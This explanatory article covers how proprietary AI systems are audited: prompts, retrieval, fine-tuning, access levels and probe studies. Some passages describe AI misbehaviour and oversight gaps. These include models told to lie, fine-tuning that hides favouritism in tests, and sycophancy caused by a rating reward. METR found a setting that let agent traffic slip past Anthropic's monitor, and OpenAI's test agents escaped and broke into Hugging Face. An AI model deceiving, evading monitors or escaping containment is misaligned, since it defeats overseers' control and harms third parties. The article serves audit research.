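# Auditing proprietary AI systems by examining their design, retrieval and fine-tuning

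## What a deployed AI system is made of and what its outputs leave unsettled

An AI audit is a structured check of an AI system against a standard, such as a fairness rule or a promise the operator makes to customers. There are two broad kinds. In an output-only audit, the auditor sends inputs to the system and judges only the answers. In a component audit, the auditor examines the parts that produce the answers: the system's design, the documents it searches, and the training that adapted its model. Component audits are harder to arrange, especially when the owner of a proprietary system keeps its parts private. They can be worth the effort because a deployed assistant is several programs working in sequence, and faults in different programs can look the same in the answer.

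### One question, followed through the system

In an invented example, a bank offers its customers a chatbot, the loan assistant, and promises that it will compare loans from across the market. A customer types: "I need £8,000 for a new roof. What's my cheapest option?"

The question first reaches a router, a small program that passes each message to one of several models. A greeting might go to a cheap, fast model and a loan question to a better one. Software then places the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, before the customer's message. These instructions cover things such as what tone to take, which claims to avoid and possibly which products to mention. Customers don't normally see the system prompt.

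The model's training ended some time ago, so it contains nothing about this week's interest rates. A retrieval pipeline fills the gap by fetching documents from an index, a searchable store that the operator maintains. It starts with query rewriting, which turns a chatty question into something closer to a search phrase ("personal loan £8,000 rates"). OpenAI's file-search tool is typical of what follows. According to its documentation, it splits a complex question into several searches, runs keyword search alongside search by meaning, and then re-ranks the results, scoring them again to keep the most relevant. By default it cuts documents into passages of 800 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and gives the model at most 20 passages, so the model doesn't see a rival bank's loan if the passage describing it ranks 21st. In Microsoft's version, a language model can write the searches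 from the question and the conversation so far, and logging what the service did is optional. If the operator leaves the log off, an auditor may later find no record of which searches ran.

The model then receives the system prompt, the retrieved passages and the question. Its weights, the numbers it learned in training, determine what it computes from this input. The loan assistant's weights come from a general-purpose model that was fine-tuned, or trained further, on examples of loan advice. The model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, converts the scores to probabilities, draws a token and repeats. Finally, an output filter might block a draft that promises the customer approval.

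Leaving out the router and the filter, the whole thing fits on one line:

$$y \sim P(\,\cdot \mid q, s, d;\ \theta), \qquad d = R(q, K)$$

Here $q$ is the question, $s$ the instructions in the system prompt, $\theta$ the weights, and $d$ the documents that the retrieval pipeline $R$ selects from the index $K$. The wavy sign means that the system draws its answer $y$ at random from a distribution, so the same question can get different answers. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) gives a longer version with eight components. It separates the original weights from two kinds of fine-tuning, and it adds the sampling settings and any adjustments the operator makes to the logits or the model's intermediate values while the model is running. In either version, the customer sees only $q$ and $y$.

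### The same answers from different causes

Suppose a consumer group sends the hypothetical loan assistant 1,000 test questions, and it recommends the bank's own loan in 620 of them (these figures are also invented). The count alone doesn't prove favouritism, since the bank's loan may be the best deal for many of those borrowers. But if the group checks and finds that 620 is far too many, it still has to work out what went wrong.

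If a bank's AI assistant favors the bank's own loans, the system prompt may contain a line such as "mention our own products where suitable", which someone can delete in an afternoon. Or the index may hold detailed, current pages on the bank's loans and only a few outdated leaflets on competitors' loans, so the search keeps returning the bank's. The bank then has to load current documents on competitors' loans and probably adjust the re-ranking too. The fault may also lie in the fine-tuning data. If the training examples came from conversations with the bank's sales staff, the model learned to recommend what sales staff recommend, and the bank needs better data and another round of training. Any two of these causes could also be present at once.

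Asking more test questions may not reveal whether a system's behavior comes from its model's weights or from a later adjustment, and Camargo gives a short proof of why. Start with a model that assigns probability $P(w)$ to each possible next token $w$, and pick any other distribution $Q$ that uses only tokens $P$ allows. Before the system draws a token, add $\log\,[Q(w)/P(w)]$ to the logit of each $w$. Probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of logits, so the new probability of $w$ is proportional to $P(w) \times Q(w)/P(w)$, which is $Q(w)$. One operator can therefore get $Q$ from a model without changing its weights, while another can train a model to produce $Q$ directly. In an invented example, a model that would pick the bank's loan with probability 0.30 and a rival's with 0.70 needs about +0.73 on the first logit and −0.61 on the second to reach 0.62 and 0.38. A tester who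 sees only the answers cannot distinguish that system from one whose weights already give 0.62.

The proof covers only adjustments to logits, and Camargo extends it to prompts, retrieval and fine-tuning by argument. Experiments on a technique called context distillation supply much of the missing evidence. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) took a model and a system prompt that improved its answers, then trained a copy without the prompt to match, token by token, what the model with the prompt would have written. On medical questions one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, scored 68.4% with no prompt, 72.2% with the prompt, and 76.7% after the training, with the prompt gone. The copy did better than the prompted model, so it was not exact, but the prompt's benefit had clearly moved into the weights. *RoDeL* (2026) describes the same procedure for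 a document. A teacher model reads the document and answers questions about it, and training then fits a small add-on to the weights so that the model gives similar answers without the document. An instruction or a leaflet can therefore produce much the same behaviour whether it is in the prompt, the index or the weights.

Two real systems will seldom answer every question the same way, and a patient tester can sometimes use the differences to tell them apart. Camargo allows that controlled experiments, timing measurements or access to token probabilities may expose a hidden adjustment. But distinguishing between possible causes with any confidence usually means changing the system's parts one at a time, which requires access to them.

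Companies have this problem with their own products. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, concerns complaints that the company's coding tool had got worse. Engineers traced the complaints to three unrelated changes: a lower default for how long the model reasons, a bug that kept deleting its earlier reasoning, and a new system-prompt line limiting the length of its replies. Each change affected different users on a different schedule, so together they looked like one broad, inconsistent decline. The engineers took over a week to find the bug, even with full access to the system. They identified the prompt line by ablation, which means removing lines and measuring what changes. xAI had also used ablation after its chatbot Grok produced offensive posts in July 2025. According to a company statement reproduced in Willison (2025), three specific lines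 of instructions caused the posts.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a problem that began in training. An update had made ChatGPT flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had combined to cause this, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company first edited the system prompt, which eased much of the problem within hours, and then rolled back the model. Similarly, a new line in the loan assistant's system prompt requiring impartiality might bring the 620 down without changing the skewed training data.

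### Four kinds of access

How much an auditor can learn about an AI system depends on what access its owner gives. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access and is the source of the usual terms for them.

- Black-box access lets the auditor send inputs and see outputs, and nothing more. The consumer group has this.
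- Grey-box access adds some internal values, such as the probabilities behind each token. The group could then see how close a rival's loan came to being the recommendation.
- White-box access opens the weights and the activations (the intermediate values a model computes while processing a particular input), and may let the auditor fine-tune the model.
- Outside-the-box access covers documents, code, data, logs and what staff know about how the system was built and is run. The loan assistant's system prompt, index and fine-tuning examples all belong here.

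Casper and colleagues also describe an intermediate form of access, called de facto white-box access, in which the auditor can run any analysis on the weights through an interface but cannot copy them.

Definitions of grey-box access vary. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) uses the term for access to the logs, system prompts and retrieval stores without the weights. Casper and colleagues would classify most of these items as outside-the-box access. An auditor whose contract promises "grey-box access" should therefore ask for a list of what it includes.

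### The 2024 argument against black-box audits

When Casper and colleagues wrote their paper, the publicly known outside audits of leading AI systems had relied on black-box access and limited documentation. They gave five reasons why this was not enough, some stronger than others. Much of the later debate starts from their paper.

Their first objection is that there are too many possible inputs to try, so testers guess at relevant ones and miss failures that ordinary test sets don't trigger. This is right for rare failures. If one question in 100,000 sets off some bad behaviour, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 1% chance of including such a question. The problem matters much less for common behaviour. If the consumer group's questions are a random sample of what customers ask, 620 out of 1,000 puts the true rate between roughly 59% and 65%, and access to the weights would not improve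 that estimate.

They also object that black-box access stops auditors from studying components separately, since a tester can't distinguish the model's behavior from that of the filter behind it. This is the identification problem again, and the strongest of the five objections. But Neumann and Singh, in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, point out that components can amplify or cancel one another, so an auditor who inspects each one alone can miss their combined effect. The incidents above support this. Anthropic's length limit hurt quality in combination with other prompt changes, and the changes behind OpenAI's flattering model had each looked beneficial on their own.

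Another objection is that black-box tests can mislead, because the choice of questions biases the result and a developer who knows the questions can tune the answers to them. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) cites the Volkswagen emissions scandal as a precedent for gaming a test. Keeping the questions secret helps prevent gaming. Badly chosen questions don't seem to be a weakness of black-box access in particular, since OpenAI and Anthropic had complete access to their own systems and their evaluations also failed to catch these problems.

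Casper and colleagues cite evidence that black-box methods often misidentify which features of an input caused a decision, and that a language model's explanation of its own reasoning tends not to match what it did. Methods have since improved somewhat. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) describes a statistical way to measure how much an answer depends on each input token, without access to the model's internals. But an outside tester can apply it only to the text they type. The loan assistant's input also includes the system prompt and the retrieved passages, which may well contain the cause of its decision.

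The last reason is that black-box findings give little help with repairs. This is mostly true, although a company with a good earlier version can sometimes restore it without first diagnosing the problem. OpenAI restored its previous model while it was still working out what had happened. A bank whose assistant had favoured the bank's own loans since launch would have no good version to restore.

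Casper and colleagues call deeper access "necessary but not sufficient for rigor", and they describe the methods for reading a model's internals as imperfect. Researchers can measure how much each extra level of access improves an audit, and the improvement depends on what auditors are trying to find out.

Output-only audits are still useful because they measure what users actually receive, after the router, retrieval pipeline and filter have acted. An auditor with only the weights would not see a skewed retrieval index. Output-only audits also need little or no cooperation from the owner, and other people can repeat them, though Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that a provider may update the system without notice between tests. Vadlamani and colleagues observe that because outside researchers and ordinary users encounter a system in real conditions, they often notice behaviour that controlled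 tests don't bring out. Anthropic said that specific, reproducible examples from users made its fixes possible.

### When no company can open the whole system

Control of an AI system is often split among several organisations, whereas the loan assistant has so far had one owner with full access. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) traces products to which at least four organisations contributed, and notes that this hinders end-to-end auditing. Neumann and Singh add that each firm can generally see and control only the components it manages, so typically nobody observes all of them. Publishing the model openly doesn't solve this, because the software around it may still be closed.

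Dehghantanha and Homayoun analyse a hypothetical case much like the loan assistant. A financial advice firm deploys another company's assistant, which starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm has the logs, the prompts and the retrieval store, and can replay conversations against the parts it controls, but it cannot inspect the model. The model's provider can test whether poisoned fine-tuning data caused the problem. A regulator that investigates afterwards has only the harmful answers, so its conclusion must be much less confident.

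Auditing has been slow to address how components are joined. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, screened 4,259 documents and found 58 on audits that make this a central concern. Nearly two-thirds of those proposed an approach instead of applying an existing one, and only about one in twenty dealt with finance. They also describe how little influence a downstream company may have over its supplier. Belo, an Argentine financial technology firm, lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning, which disrupted more than 60 accounts, and its only recourse was an online form.

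Suppose that in the invented case the bank wrote the system prompt and holds the documents, a cloud company runs the search service, and a contractor fine-tuned a model that a fourth firm developed. The bank can read its own prompt and list every document in the index, but it may be unable to see how the cloud company's re-ranker scores them. It has to ask the contractor for the fine-tuning data, and the contractor's agreement with the developer may restrict what it can hand over. An auditor invited by the bank can get, at most, what the bank itself can get.

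## Choosing the audit question and the access it needs

An auditor has to decide what to find out before asking the bank for anything. "The assistant is biased" is too vague to test. The consumer group can cite the 620 recommendations out of 1,000 (the invented count from earlier), the bank can reply that its loans are often the cheapest, and no further evidence would make either side concede.

### From a worry to a claim

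Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, describe what a claim must contain before anyone can judge the evidence for it. Their subject is robustness, which is whether a system keeps behaving acceptably when conditions change, but the list works for favouritism too. A claim has to name the thing under examination, the behaviour, the conditions, and the acceptance criterion, meaning the result that counts as a pass. For the loan assistant, an invented claim might read:

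> When a customer asks the assistant on the bank's website about an unsecured loan of under £25,000, it recommends, in at most 5% of cases, the bank's loan over a cheaper one that the customer qualifies for.

The bank's claim is about the assistant that customers use, so testing the model on its own wouldn't count. Someone has to decide which lenders make up the market, and whether "cheaper" means a lower monthly payment or less repaid in total. The 5% figure is also a choice, and the auditor should fix it before seeing any results. The conditions matter because, as Owotogbe and colleagues stress, evidence gathered under one condition doesn't establish anything about another, so a pass on small unsecured loans wouldn't show that the assistant would pass on mortgages. Owotogbe and colleagues also asked 128 practitioners to rate 43 draft requirements for audits of this kind, and the one requirement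 the practitioners added concerned components that outside suppliers control. The bank's claim should therefore specify whether "the assistant" includes the search service that the cloud company runs.

Testing the claim in this form requires a different count from the 620. Suppose the consumer group checks every answer and finds 240 (also an invented figure) in which the assistant recommended the bank's loan although a cheaper one was available. That is 24%, or between 21% and 27% after allowing for sampling error, so the claim is false. If the group had found 40, the range would be about 3% to just over 5%, and the group would need to ask more questions.

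Claims about the parts of a system, by contrast, often concern every item in some record, such as "No version of the system prompt in use in March told the assistant to favour the bank's loans". *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) sets out three verdicts for such claims, using the example of a policy on outgoing emails. The claim is contradicted if the records establish one violation. It is supported only if there is evidence that the records cover every case and each case conforms. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record. One March prompt with the offending line would therefore contradict the bank's claim, but a clean prompt dated 31 March would not be enough to support it. If the bank has overwritten the earlier prompts and kept no history, the claim is undecidable, and the auditor would report that the prompt versions before 31 March are missing.

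### Which part settles which claim

The table applies this to five invented claims about the loan assistant. The last column gives the least access that could settle each claim, assuming the bank provides what it says it is providing.

| Claim | Component | Evidence | Least access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women with the same finances get the bank's loan recommended equally often, to within 5 percentage points | The whole system | Answers to several hundred comparable questions for each group | Black-box, with enough queries |
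| No standing instruction favoured the bank's loans in March | System prompt | Every version of the prompt, with dates | Outside-the-box: the prompts and their change history |
| The assistant works from documents that cover rival loans as fully and as currently as the bank's | Index and retrieval pipeline | The documents and their dates; the passages fetched for test questions | Outside-the-box: the index and the retrieval logs |
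| Nobody used customers' complaint files to fine-tune the model | Fine-tuning data | The training examples, with records showing that the set is complete | Outside-the-box: the data and the training records |
| Fine-tuning did not teach the model to favour the bank's loans while hiding this in tests | Weights | Differences between the model and its base model, the version before fine-tuning | White-box, to both models |

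Only one of the five needs the weights. Three need documents, data or logs, which an auditor could examine without access to the model. But those records can't settle every claim. In *Auditing AI*, Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues consider an auditor who has only the training data of a hiring system. The same data can produce a model that discriminates or one that doesn't, depending on what the developer does with them, so the auditor can't tell which one the employer is using.

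Refuting a claim sometimes takes less access than supporting it. If the loan assistant reproduces a passage from a real complaint file that appears nowhere in its prompt or index, that is strong evidence against the fourth claim, and an ordinary user might be able to find it. Ten thousand questions without such a passage would only weakly support the claim. The fifth claim is also easier to refute than to support, even with white-box access, because tools that read a model's internals may find a concealed habit but can also miss one. The extra access can still matter a great deal. In one exercise with a deliberately planted objective, a team with the weights and training data uncovered it, while a team limited to black-box access did not.

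An audit can also end with more confidence in some claims than in others. In the hypothetical fraud case that Dehghantanha and Homayoun analyse, the advice firm replays the suspicious entry from its retrieval store and finds that the entry alone doesn't reproduce the bad advice. This weakens the explanation that the entry was to blame, but doesn't establish another. The model's provider then traces the behaviour to poisoned fine-tuning examples. The firm's incident report grades its confidence in the two findings separately, with high confidence for the fine-tuning and medium for what happened in the firm's own software, a difference that a single grade would have hidden.

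### Trading access against questions and computing power

An auditor who can't see inside a model may be able to make up for it by asking the model more questions or using more computing power. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how far this works on three audit tasks.

Their method replaces the human auditor with a probe, a small neural network trained to carry out the audit. They vary three things: how much of the audited model the probe has access to ($\ell$), how many queries it gets ($n$), and how many parameters it has ($p$), a proxy for computing power. At the lowest access level, the probe receives only the model's answers. The next level adds logits or token probabilities. Higher levels add the activations of the model's hidden layers, the stages of computation between input and output, starting with the layer nearest the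 output. They train probes at every combination of the three and record the best score for each as $P(\ell, n, p)$.

A level curve joins the combinations that score the same:

$$\{(\ell, n, p) : P(\ell, n, p) = c\}$$

Each curve joins probes that score equally. If a probe with few queries and deep access is on the same curve as one with many queries and shallow access, the auditor can swap one resource for the other. If the curves run parallel to the access axis, more access does not improve the score. Only a researcher who already has full access and knows the right answers can draw these curves, so auditors can consult them before an audit but can't use them to conduct one. Each score is a lower bound on what is possible with those resources, because a better method might score higher.

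**Fairness gaps.** They trained 1,650 small classifiers, programs that sort each case into one of two classes, on synthetic data with five input features. One feature marked which of two groups a case belonged to. The fairness gap is the difference between the groups' average predictions:

$$\Delta = \big|\,\mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid A=1] - \mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid A=0]\,\big|$$

Here $f(x)$ is the classifier's prediction for case $x$, and $A$ is the group. Training penalized some classifiers for a gap and rewarded others for one, so the gaps varied widely. The probe then had to estimate the gap of an unseen classifier from between 4 and 100 queries.

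More queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the probe had at least about 10,000 parameters. A bigger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, and deeper access by only 0.01 to 0.03. The small gain from deeper access is expected, because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, which the auditor can already see.

By ordinary sampling arithmetic, an auditor of the loan assistant needs about 770 independent questions for each group to measure the difference between men and women to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence and in the worst case. The bank barely hinders this audit by keeping its weights secret, but capping the auditor at 50 questions a day would stretch it to about a month.

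**Substituted answers.** In this test, the developer cheats by returning the model's response to a different case from the one it was asked about, and the probe has to detect the substitution. Goyal and colleagues trained another 1,500 small classifiers and gave the probe between 1 and 1,400 query points for each. They scored the probe by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen cheat above a randomly chosen honest response (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

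With predictions alone, the AUROC stayed at about 0.50 regardless of the number of queries or the size of the probe. A bare yes or no contains no trace of the case that produced it. Averaged over the query and computing budgets, adding the logit raised the AUROC by 0.08, then the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. The resulting AUROC of about 0.69 is still far from reliable, though the average includes some very small budgets. Using more than about 100 queries per model improved the results little. The layer nearest the input probably helps because it retains details of the case that later layers lose.

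The access an auditor needs also depends on how carefully the developer cheats. In the main experiment, the developer chose a substitute that was similar to the real case but got the opposite prediction with about the same confidence. In a simpler version that ignored confidence, the substitutes tended to be borderline cases with logits near zero, and the auditor could catch nearly all of them from the logit alone. A more thorough developer would also forge the activations. Goyal and colleagues expect that to be difficult across many layers, but they didn't simulate it.

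The third task, detecting lies, used four real open-weight language models, whose weights anyone can download. The transcripts came from Liars' Bench, a public collection of honest and dishonest model replies. A user asks whether a simple statement is true, such as "Bishkek is a name of a city", while the system prompt tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave the wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right. The researchers gave the probe the question and the reply but not the system prompt, and tested it on statements outside its training set.

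On average, 3,000 transcripts with token probabilities but no hidden layers, a grey-box setting, gave an AUROC of 0.90, while the reply text alone gave 0.86. With one hidden layer, 100 transcripts gave 0.92 and 3,000 gave 0.98. Each further hidden layer added 0.01 or less. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035, and plain logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, did roughly as well as the best neural probes.

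The averages suggest that a little access beats a lot of data. The results for each model are less tidy:

| Model | 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layers | 100 transcripts, one hidden layer | 3,000 transcripts, one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 0.883 | 0.849 | 0.961 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.932 | 0.930 | 0.984 |
| Llama 70B | 0.915 | 0.936 | 0.984 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.884 | 0.983 | 0.996 |

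The extra transcripts helped more than the hidden layer on Mistral, and the two helped equally on Gemma. Most of the average advantage for access comes from Qwen. Without Qwen, the averages are 0.910 for the many transcripts and 0.905 for the hidden layer. More data can therefore substitute for access, but an auditor can't assume that the trade-off measured on one model applies to another. On all four models, having both was better than having either one alone.

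Running all of the roughly 20,800 transcripts through the four models to collect their activations took only 2.4 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for an hour). The hard part of this kind of audit is getting permission, and perhaps getting 3,000 replies correctly labelled as lies or not.

### Why the lie detectors failed on new lies

The figures above are for probes tested on the same kind of lie they were trained on. Goyal and colleagues then tested them, without retraining, on three other kinds. In the first, a user states a harmful purpose and the model denies knowing something it knows. In the second, under similar pressure, the model picks a wrong option in a multiple-choice question. In the third, the model describes itself as the opposite of what it normally says it is. With the most data and full access, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the familiar lies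 to 0.67 on the new ones.

The likely explanation is that the probes learned something narrower than lying. In the training transcripts, the lies came from models instructed to deceive. Although the probe's input excluded that instruction, the model had processed it, and it presumably left traces in the activations. A probe can score very well by detecting those traces, which are missing when a model lies for some other reason. Consistent with this, the drop on Llama was smallest for the false self-descriptions, where the system prompt can also tell the model to lie.

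It would also explain why more access sometimes hurt. On the multiple-choice lies, the probe for Llama scored 0.41 from the reply text, 0.57 with token probabilities added, and 0.49 with all the hidden layers added. Mistral's scores were 0.46, 0.56 and 0.47. The probe received the token probabilities as only eight summary numbers, but it received each hidden layer as 256 numbers, which gave it more room to learn the quirks of one kind of lie. Extra transcripts had a similar effect, lowering scores on new lies by 0.015 to 0.028 on average when the probe had access to hidden layers. But Qwen showed no significant decline on the multiple-choice lies, and on the denials of knowledge, access to the hidden layers raised its score from 0.63 to 0.87. The researchers consider this explanation plausible but did not test it directly.

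A detector trained on false statements about cities could therefore miss the loan assistant's false statement about interest rates, and the auditor might not find out. The auditor can address this by testing the detector on examples of that same lie before relying on it. This requires some conversations in which the auditor knows that the assistant had been shown the cheaper loan and denied that it existed.

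These findings have limited application to commercial products. Two of the three studies used tiny classifiers on synthetic data, which are very different from a chatbot with a retrieval pipeline. The third used large models, but only for one audit task and on benchmark transcripts. More important here, none of them tested access to training data, documents or logs, which three of the five claims in the table require, though Goyal and colleagues suggest extending their method to those. None of the tasks involved identifying which component caused a behaviour. It would be surprising if more queries could replace access to the bank's prompt history as they replaced access to a hidden layer on Mistral, but nobody seems to have measured this.

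### How much to take on trust

The claim table rests on the assumption that the bank is honest, and the study of substituted answers shows what can happen when that assumption fails. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) build their whole scheme in *Frontier AI Auditing* around this problem. They propose four AI Assurance Levels for audits of the companies that develop the most capable models. The levels differ in what the auditor may see and, above all, in how much the auditor has to take the company's word for.

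| Level | Typical length | Main access | What it can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of the system, with logits; some internal information; written statements by the company | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access; samples of logs and training data; staff interviews; records of decisions | Problems in whatever the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
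| 3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; several independent teams; unannounced inspections | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

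The cost figures are loose estimates, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge. In January 2026 they considered only level 1, the lowest, to be achievable immediately. They recommended it as a minimum for frontier systems, with level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Levels 3 and 4 still needed research. They also use "black-box" slightly differently from usual, applying it to level 1 access even though that includes logits.

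Brundage and colleagues also list nearly 40 things an auditor might ask for. Some are obvious, such as queries, weights, system prompts, routing rules and logs. Others are easy for a technical auditor to forget, such as approval emails, minutes of board meetings, user complaints, and a walkthrough in which someone traces a piece of work from start to finish while the auditor watches. The list is a good checklist, but an auditor of the loan assistant would have to add to it, because it has no entry for a retrieval index and the closest entry to fine-tuning data is for summaries of training data. They say that the list is not exhaustive.

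Every row of the claim table raises the same question of trust, even though a bank's chatbot hardly calls for surprise inspections of data centres. To check the system prompt, for example, an auditor might accept a file emailed by the bank and a manager's signed statement that this is the prompt. A more demanding auditor would compare the file with the prompts recorded in the serving logs and interview the person who last edited it. Both auditors are checking the same claim about the same component, but the second can rule out a mistake, and perhaps a lie, where the first has to assume there is none. The auditor therefore needs to decide how much dishonesty the audit should withstand before determining the least access it requires.

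### Everything, or the least that settles the claim

The main objection to asking for full access comes from Cen and colleagues, who looked for the minimum an audit needs. An auditor with the training data, the training procedure, the untrained model and the trained one could rebuild the product, so a company that fears a leak will resist handing over all four. Cen and colleagues think the training procedure exposes the most trade secrets, but that an auditor can learn little from it alone about how the trained model behaves. They compare black-box access to being allowed to crash-test a car, and consider it more than enough in many cases. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, also make black-box access to the trained model the minimum. They add that such an audit doesn't depend on how a system works inside, so the same procedure can be used on many systems.

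More material also gives an auditor more ways to go wrong, as with the lie detectors that got worse with more access. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) raises the possibility that a report may rest on internal evidence from the wrong case. An impressive chart of activations can also make a conclusion look better supported than it is.

The minimal request has a serious weakness, though, because it assumes that the auditor knows where to look. If the consumer group suspects the prompt, asks only for the prompt, and finds nothing, it has cleared just one of several components, yet the bank may be tempted to announce that it has passed an audit. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for treating one part as if it were enough to judge the whole. They want access to be proportionate to an audit's scope and the assurance it is supposed to give, so not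 every audit would need full access, but their higher levels let the auditor pursue a concern into other parts of the system.

Auditors also have reason to make the larger request at the start because some evidence disappears quickly. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank the evidence in an AI system by how fast it disappears. The full text the model received, including the prompt and retrieved passages, is usually lost as soon as the request ends unless someone logged it. An index changes whenever somebody updates a document, so an auditor who starts with a modest request in March and reaches the index in June may find that it has changed. Weights and training data last much longer, but the developer usually holds them, out of reach of whoever noticed the harm.

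The two positions can be reconciled because evidence can be preserved before anyone reads it. On the first day, the auditor can ask the bank to save dated, frozen copies of the prompts, index, logs, weights and fine-tuning data, which exposes no trade secrets. The auditor can then ask to read only what the current claim requires, under an agreement that sets out in advance which findings will open the next part. For the loan assistant, the black-box test comes first, since it shows whether there is anything to explain. If the assistant fails, the auditor reads the prompts and the index, which are easy to examine. The auditor moves on to the fine-tuning data and the weights only if the prompts and the index don't account for the excess. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) argues that even when outsiders have no agreement, an audit with minimal access can create momentum for more.

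If the bank still refuses access at some stage, the auditor marks the affected claim "undecidable" and names the missing record, so that readers don't assume the claim passed. Brundage and colleagues would go further and have auditors draw an adverse inference when a company withholds access without adequate justification, as financial auditors do. That seems fair if the bank holds the fine-tuning data, but it is harder to justify if the contractor holds the data and has refused the bank's request for it.

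## Access that AI companies grant to outside auditors

A company that turns an auditor away may have something to hide, or it may have ordinary commercial or legal reasons, some of which an auditor can negotiate around. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI let outside auditors work on their premises, and several of the auditors published the terms of their access. The bank in the running example has less at stake than either company, but it would probably raise many of the same objections.

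### Why companies hold back

Even narrow access can expose valuable information. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which people with only a model's public interface worked out some of its hidden characteristics, extracted training data, or trained a new model to imitate it. An auditor working inside the company sees more, some of it by accident. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) examine arrangements that give outside auditors roughly an employee's access to a company's systems, staff and documents. They point out that such an auditor may overhear discussions of unrelated projects or pick up know-how that nobody has written down.

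Theft of the weights is a separate worry, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. When an auditor connects over the internet, an attacker who breaks into the auditor's network may be able to use the same connection to steal the weights, remove safety controls or insert a hidden trigger for bad behaviour.

For a bank, customers' privacy may matter more than either. The loan assistant's logs contain what people earn and owe, and the bank can't share them with an outside auditor just because the audit is worthwhile.

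Companies also have legal reasons to avoid creating a written record of their faults. Charnock and colleagues give the example of Capital One, an American bank that a federal court ordered to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. As long as audits are voluntary, a company that agrees to one takes on a risk that its competitors can avoid by refusing. Finally, audits take up staff time, because employees have to vet the auditors, set up their computers, escort them and explain how everything works.

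### What the safeguards cost the audit

Working on site removes much of the risk of theft, since the auditor uses the company's devices and the weights never leave the premises. Other industries have done this for years. The European Central Bank's inspectors work in a lockable room at the bank they are inspecting, with read-only access to its systems. In American patent cases, lawyers may read the other side's source code on a secured computer but can't copy it.

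Working on site can also give auditors better evidence. In March 2026 a staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, spent three weeks attacking the system Anthropic used to monitor its internal AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps). METR found that changing one software setting made the system mislabel an agent's traffic, so the traffic would probably never reach the monitor. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure. A copy of the system built for remote testers might not have had the flaw.

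A company that controls the room where the auditor works can log which files the auditor opens and may insist on reviewing the auditor's notes. Charnock and colleagues warn that too much of this control undermines the audit's independence. They also warn that the company's staff may censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to places the auditor can't see.

A more cautious company might offer supervised queries, in which the auditor writes the tests and the company's staff run them. This protects the weights and training methods. Charnock and colleagues suggest it as a starting point for tests on unfinished models. But unless there is a technical way to check, the auditor has to trust that staff ran the right tests on the right model. Every follow-up question also requires another request.

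As a further compromise, a company can give auditors a sample of its training data, since the data is mostly sensitive in bulk. Whether a sample is enough depends on the claim being checked. Suppose the loan assistant's fine-tuning set has 50,000 examples, five of which come from customers' complaint files (invented figures). A random sample of 500 would probably reveal a general slant towards the bank's loans, but would have only about a 5% chance of including any of those five. Removing personal details from logs can also prevent some checks. If the bank deletes customers' sex to protect their privacy, the auditor can't use those logs to check whether men and women get the same recommendations.

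Redaction has the advantage of letting the auditor see everything while withholding information only from readers. A company can also approve disclosures fact by fact. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their most capable internal models and the models' unedited reasoning, and each approved which non-public information METR could reveal.

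These measures do little about the risks of embarrassment and lawsuits. An auditor can promise to warn the company if a court demands information and to ask the court to treat it confidentially, but not to defy the court. Charnock and colleagues say companies will mostly have to accept the risk of embarrassment, since an audit that couldn't find anything embarrassing would provide little assurance.

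### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their closed environment and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate. They published their findings in August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

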